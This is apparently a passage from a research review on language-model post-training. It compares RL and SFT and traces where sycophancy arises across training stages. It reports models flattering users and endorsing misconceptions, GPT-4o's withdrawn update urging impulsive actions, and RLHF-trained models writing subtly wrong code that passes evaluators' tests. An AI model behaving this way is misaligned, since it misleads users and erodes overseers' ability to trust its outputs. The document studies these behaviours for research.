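*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tests how much these effects depend on an earlier SFT stage. The researchers saved checkpoints while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint in three ways, with SFT alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. All three methods used the same mathematics questions, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers.

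After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model saw no worked solutions during that training.

The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 also depended on the order of training. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas applying it directly to the pretraining checkpoint raised both. The researchers suggest that SFT had already taught the model solutions to the same questions, leaving reinforcement learning to refine them. Using different questions for the two stages would test this.

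The variety of the SFT data also mattered here. The main SFT runs used one solution per question. With about 23 solutions per question, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, both kinds of SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' argument.

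Several details limit these conclusions:

- Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the reported results leave them out. Early reinforcement learning is therefore less reliable than the averages suggest.
- The reward also covered formatting, so part of the early gain may come from learning to present an answer properly.
- Direct reinforcement learning did less well against SFT on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap, while a model four times as large gained no more from reinforcement learning.
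- A higher pass@32 means that the model can solve more questions. It doesn't mean that the model solves each one in more ways, so it isn't a measure of diversity in the sense that Kirk and colleagues used.

### From checked answers to human preferences

RLHF also trains a model on its own responses, so the argument about forgetting should partly apply to it. That argument can't fully explain forgetting under RLHF, because InstructGPT needed pretraining text mixed into its reinforcement learning to limit forgetting. RLHF's effect on diversity should also depend on earlier training, so measuring only an RLHF stage that follows a narrow SFT stage will make RLHF look harmless to diversity.

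The results on generalisation are harder to transfer because a reward model may misjudge responses unlike those its raters saw, whereas a program that checks arithmetic is as accurate on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that with a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features, a bound on the generalisation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data would halve the bound. Such guarantees normally concern new examples from the same source as the training data, so they wouldn't cover a move from Reddit posts to news articles.

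A reward model can also score one correct answer above another for its tone or length. This can push a model towards a narrower style during RLHF, a pressure that is absent when training on checked answers. RL-Zero's 93% therefore can't be used to estimate how much diversity RLHF would preserve if applied directly to a base model.

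## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Researchers most often attribute it to preference training, arguing that raters favour agreement and that the policy picks up this preference through the reward model. Experiments support parts of this argument, but the term covers several behaviours, and the same training can make one more common and another rarer.

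### Agreement with opinions before RLHF

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested models that varied in size and amount of RLHF training. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that large pretrained models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced that agreement.

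Later papers sometimes cite this work for nearly the opposite claim. Blank and colleagues, for instance, list it among the studies showing that sycophantic agreement originates in post-training. A base model could agree without any tendency to please, because in ordinary text people who describe themselves as conservative usually go on to express conservative opinions. On this reading, the agreement comes from pretraining, and RLHF failed to remove it.

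Results for other base models were mixed. Yao and colleagues report that in a 2023 rerun of the questions about language-processing research, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user little or no more often than chance, while some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed more often than chance. Another team found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

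Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated the opinion test on three open pipelines. The base models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, so they tended to agree even before any preference training, as Perez and colleagues had found. After further training, the finished models sided with the user 92% to 94% of the time.

### What raters prefer

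Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters really do prefer agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big),$$

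where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether a response won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. However, a 6-point advantage corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, and with that gap ideal RLHF at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of such a response by about 11.

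The feature doesn't distinguish agreeing with a correct belief from agreeing with a mistaken one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took this into account in three datasets, including HH-RLHF. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable preference for agreement when the user is right.

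Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored a response that endorsed the misconception higher than a correction 95% of the time. But people had written the corrections without explanation, while each endorsing response was the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model. The 95% may therefore largely reflect a preference for detailed, persuasive writing.

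The reward model usually scored corrections that explained the user's mistake above responses that endorsed it, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers did not hold the beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from persuasive writing than from flattery.

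### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues then measured three kinds of sycophancy while optimising against the Claude 2 reward model. For best-of-N, they sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For reinforcement learning, they tested checkpoints from Claude 2's own training.

| Kind | What it measures | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
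|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Warmer comments on a text if the user likes it than if the user dislikes it | No decrease reported | Rose |
| Answer | Changes in accuracy when the user suggests what the answer is or isn't | Fell | No increase reported |
| Mimicry | Analysing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave it | Fell | Rose |

Mimicry fell under best-of-N and rose during reinforcement learning, although the reward model was the same. Best-of-N chose among responses to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning started from a different model and trained on other prompts. Either difference could explain the reversal. A best-of-N trial can therefore show the opposite effect from RLHF if its starting model or prompts differ.

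Sharma and colleagues found that some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, though their paper shows the amounts only in a chart. They infer that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They also argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the behaviour if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the training prompts may seldom have given the model a chance to flatter anyone.

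A final test suggests that the reward model discouraged sycophancy, but weakly. The team told a model to endorse misconceptions, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception, and selected the response that the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful responses above sycophantic ones would have reduced this to about 25%. This fits the tests by Shapira and colleagues, in which public reward models scored agreement above correction on only a minority of prompts.

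### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, quoted in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

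In its fuller account, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says each change may have contributed.

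Changes that look harmless separately could cause problems together. Suppose an agreeing response scores 0.5 points below a correction, and each of two changes raises its score by 0.3. With either change alone, the agreeing response is still 0.2 points behind, but with both it is 0.1 points ahead. Removing either change would undo the whole effect, as would removing either of two sets of training examples when both are needed.

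OpenAI could separate the effects of the three changes it names only by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measuring sycophancy in all of them. It reports no such experiment, and the rollback removed every change at once. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. The results of its general tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

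The account is still useful because it comes from people who knew which rewards were used. It gives strong reason to suspect user ratings, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy they would have caused alone. The ratings were also thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas RLHF in the narrow sense uses comparisons between two responses.

### Wrong answers that people accept

RLHF could also teach a model to win approval without agreeing with anyone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines whether RLHF makes people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. The researchers had people judge outputs from the model before and after RLHF, then compared those judgements with the correct labels. They used standard training rather than a reward designed to produce deception.

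The important measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept. It can rise for two reasons, as this invented example of 100 programs shows:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with an obvious bug (people miss 10%) | 40 | 20 |
| Programs with a subtle bug (people miss 60%) | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 16 of 60 (27%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

People accept a larger share of the wrong programs after RLHF. The model may have fixed only the obvious bugs, in which case fewer wrong programs get through overall. More worryingly, it may have made its errors harder to find. The programming experiment found signs of both: after RLHF, the models made fewer of the errors that people commonly check for, but they also wrote less readable code and partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Reporting accepted wrong answers as a share of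 all answers, as well as of wrong ones, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

In both cases the evaluators' approval becomes a less reliable guide to correctness. But a test for agreement with false claims would miss a program with a hidden bug, because writing one doesn't involve agreeing with anything the user believes.

### Opinions, pushback and social advice at each stage

Yang and colleagues applied three tests to every main checkpoint of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The first was the opinion test. In the second, SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer about mathematics or medicine with rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to citations. The third, ELEPHANT, covers personal advice and moral dilemmas, and counts responses that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing. Scores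 are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
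| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social advice | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

DPO made Tülu 3 agree with users' opinions 7.2 points more often and give way under pushback 5.8 points less often. SFT had larger opposing effects in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, raising the social score by 31 and 27 points and lowering the pushback score by 18 and 8. Most of SmolLM3's rise in agreement with opinions came from mid-training, which came between the base model and SFT. SFT then more than doubled its pushback score from 24.5%, but the score stayed below the base model's. These measures don't move together, so averaging them would hide most of what each stage does.

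Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage used no human preferences, and the experiment doesn't show why it had this effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as the models after preference training and at least 85% as high as the final models. These percentages look large because they are measured from zero rather than from a neutral score. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Olmo 3's SFT model was 29.6 points above neutral and the final model was 43.5 points above, so SFT and earlier stages account for 68% of the final excess, not 85%. The general pattern still holds for the social test, and SFT likewise produced most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour in the Google DeepMind comparison.

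The team also measured how strongly training examples activate an internal direction for sycophancy. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This is weak evidence that SFT contributes more, because preference training depends on the difference between two responses, not on their average. The preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. High-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly represent a cheerful tone.

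A large effect at SFT doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause either, because models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Praise and validation

None of the three tests measures praise directly. The closest measure is ELEPHANT's score for emotional validation, which rose sharply at SFT in every model family. Acceptance of the user's framing was already common in the base models and changed much less. But a response can validate someone's feelings without praising their work, so these results don't establish when excessive praise appears.

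The feedback measure in Sharma and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring praise, because it compares a model's comments on the same text when the user says they like it and when the user says they dislike it. This measure rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues cite research that found separate directions for agreement and flattery in models' activations, so training could plausibly change one without changing the other. Testing this would require measuring both at every stage of the same training pipeline.

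### Claims inside the question

How often a model changes its answer depends on how firmly it held the answer as well as on how much the user influenced it. Yao and colleagues separated these in 13 open checkpoints using multiple-choice questions. If a is the model's own answer and b is the option the user suggests, its lead is

$$L=\log p(a)-\log p(b),$$

and the push is the fall in L after the suggestion. The model can switch to b only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

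A base model might give its answer 60% and the suggested option 20%, a lead of 1.1 in natural-log probability. A post-trained model might give them 97% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A suggestion that reduced each lead by 2 would change only the base model's answer. The post-trained model would look more resistant even though the suggestion had influenced both equally.

In the experiment, post-training made the typical lead between 2 and 20 times as large. As a result, many models changed their answers less often when the suggestion came with the question. A professor's claim already influenced the base models more than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the stronger of the two suggestions was the same for the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

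However, much of this effect in base models may not be deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about 1 unit of log-odds beyond that. The added effect was 2 to 4 units in the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but remained near the base model's level in the Llama 3.1 family. Deference to claims therefore starts in pretraining, but some post-training recipes strengthen it considerably.

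### Objections after the answer

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer, then objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base did, even when both had been equally confident in them. Tülu 3 did this most after SFT and less after DPO, whereas OLMo 2 did it more after every stage.

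This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose base models had the highest pushback scores. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals with arguments and citations and had models answer in free text, whereas Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and had to exclude OLMo 2's base model because it stopped giving one. A base model may also appear to give in if its second answer is unreliable. Measuring how often the answer changes after a neutral message, such as a request for a final answer, would help correct for this.

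The results for DPO are more consistent across tests. It lowered Tülu 3's rate in all three studies, by 5.8 points in Yang and colleagues' test and by 4.4 in Blank and colleagues'. It raised Olmo 3's rate by 3.3 and 19.1 points in the same two tests, respectively. The size of the effect thus depends heavily on the objection. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Because the SFT rate was already so high, a researcher who used only those objections would have missed DPO's effect.

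Blank and colleagues traced the difference between the two pipelines to the preference pairs. They kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and DPO prompts but took the preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, as in half of Olmo 3's data. The resulting model gave way 27.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the official DPO model. Across 15 runs with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. DPO also raised the rate in OLMo 2, whose pairs came from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3's did, so the use of two fixed teachers doesn't fully explain the effect.

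The pairs contained hardly any examples of the behaviour. Only 11 of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred response didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Anyone who read those labels would have expected DPO to reduce sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a probe ranked as most suspicious didn't help either. Applying the covariance formula to pushback would require scored responses to it, and the dataset had almost none.
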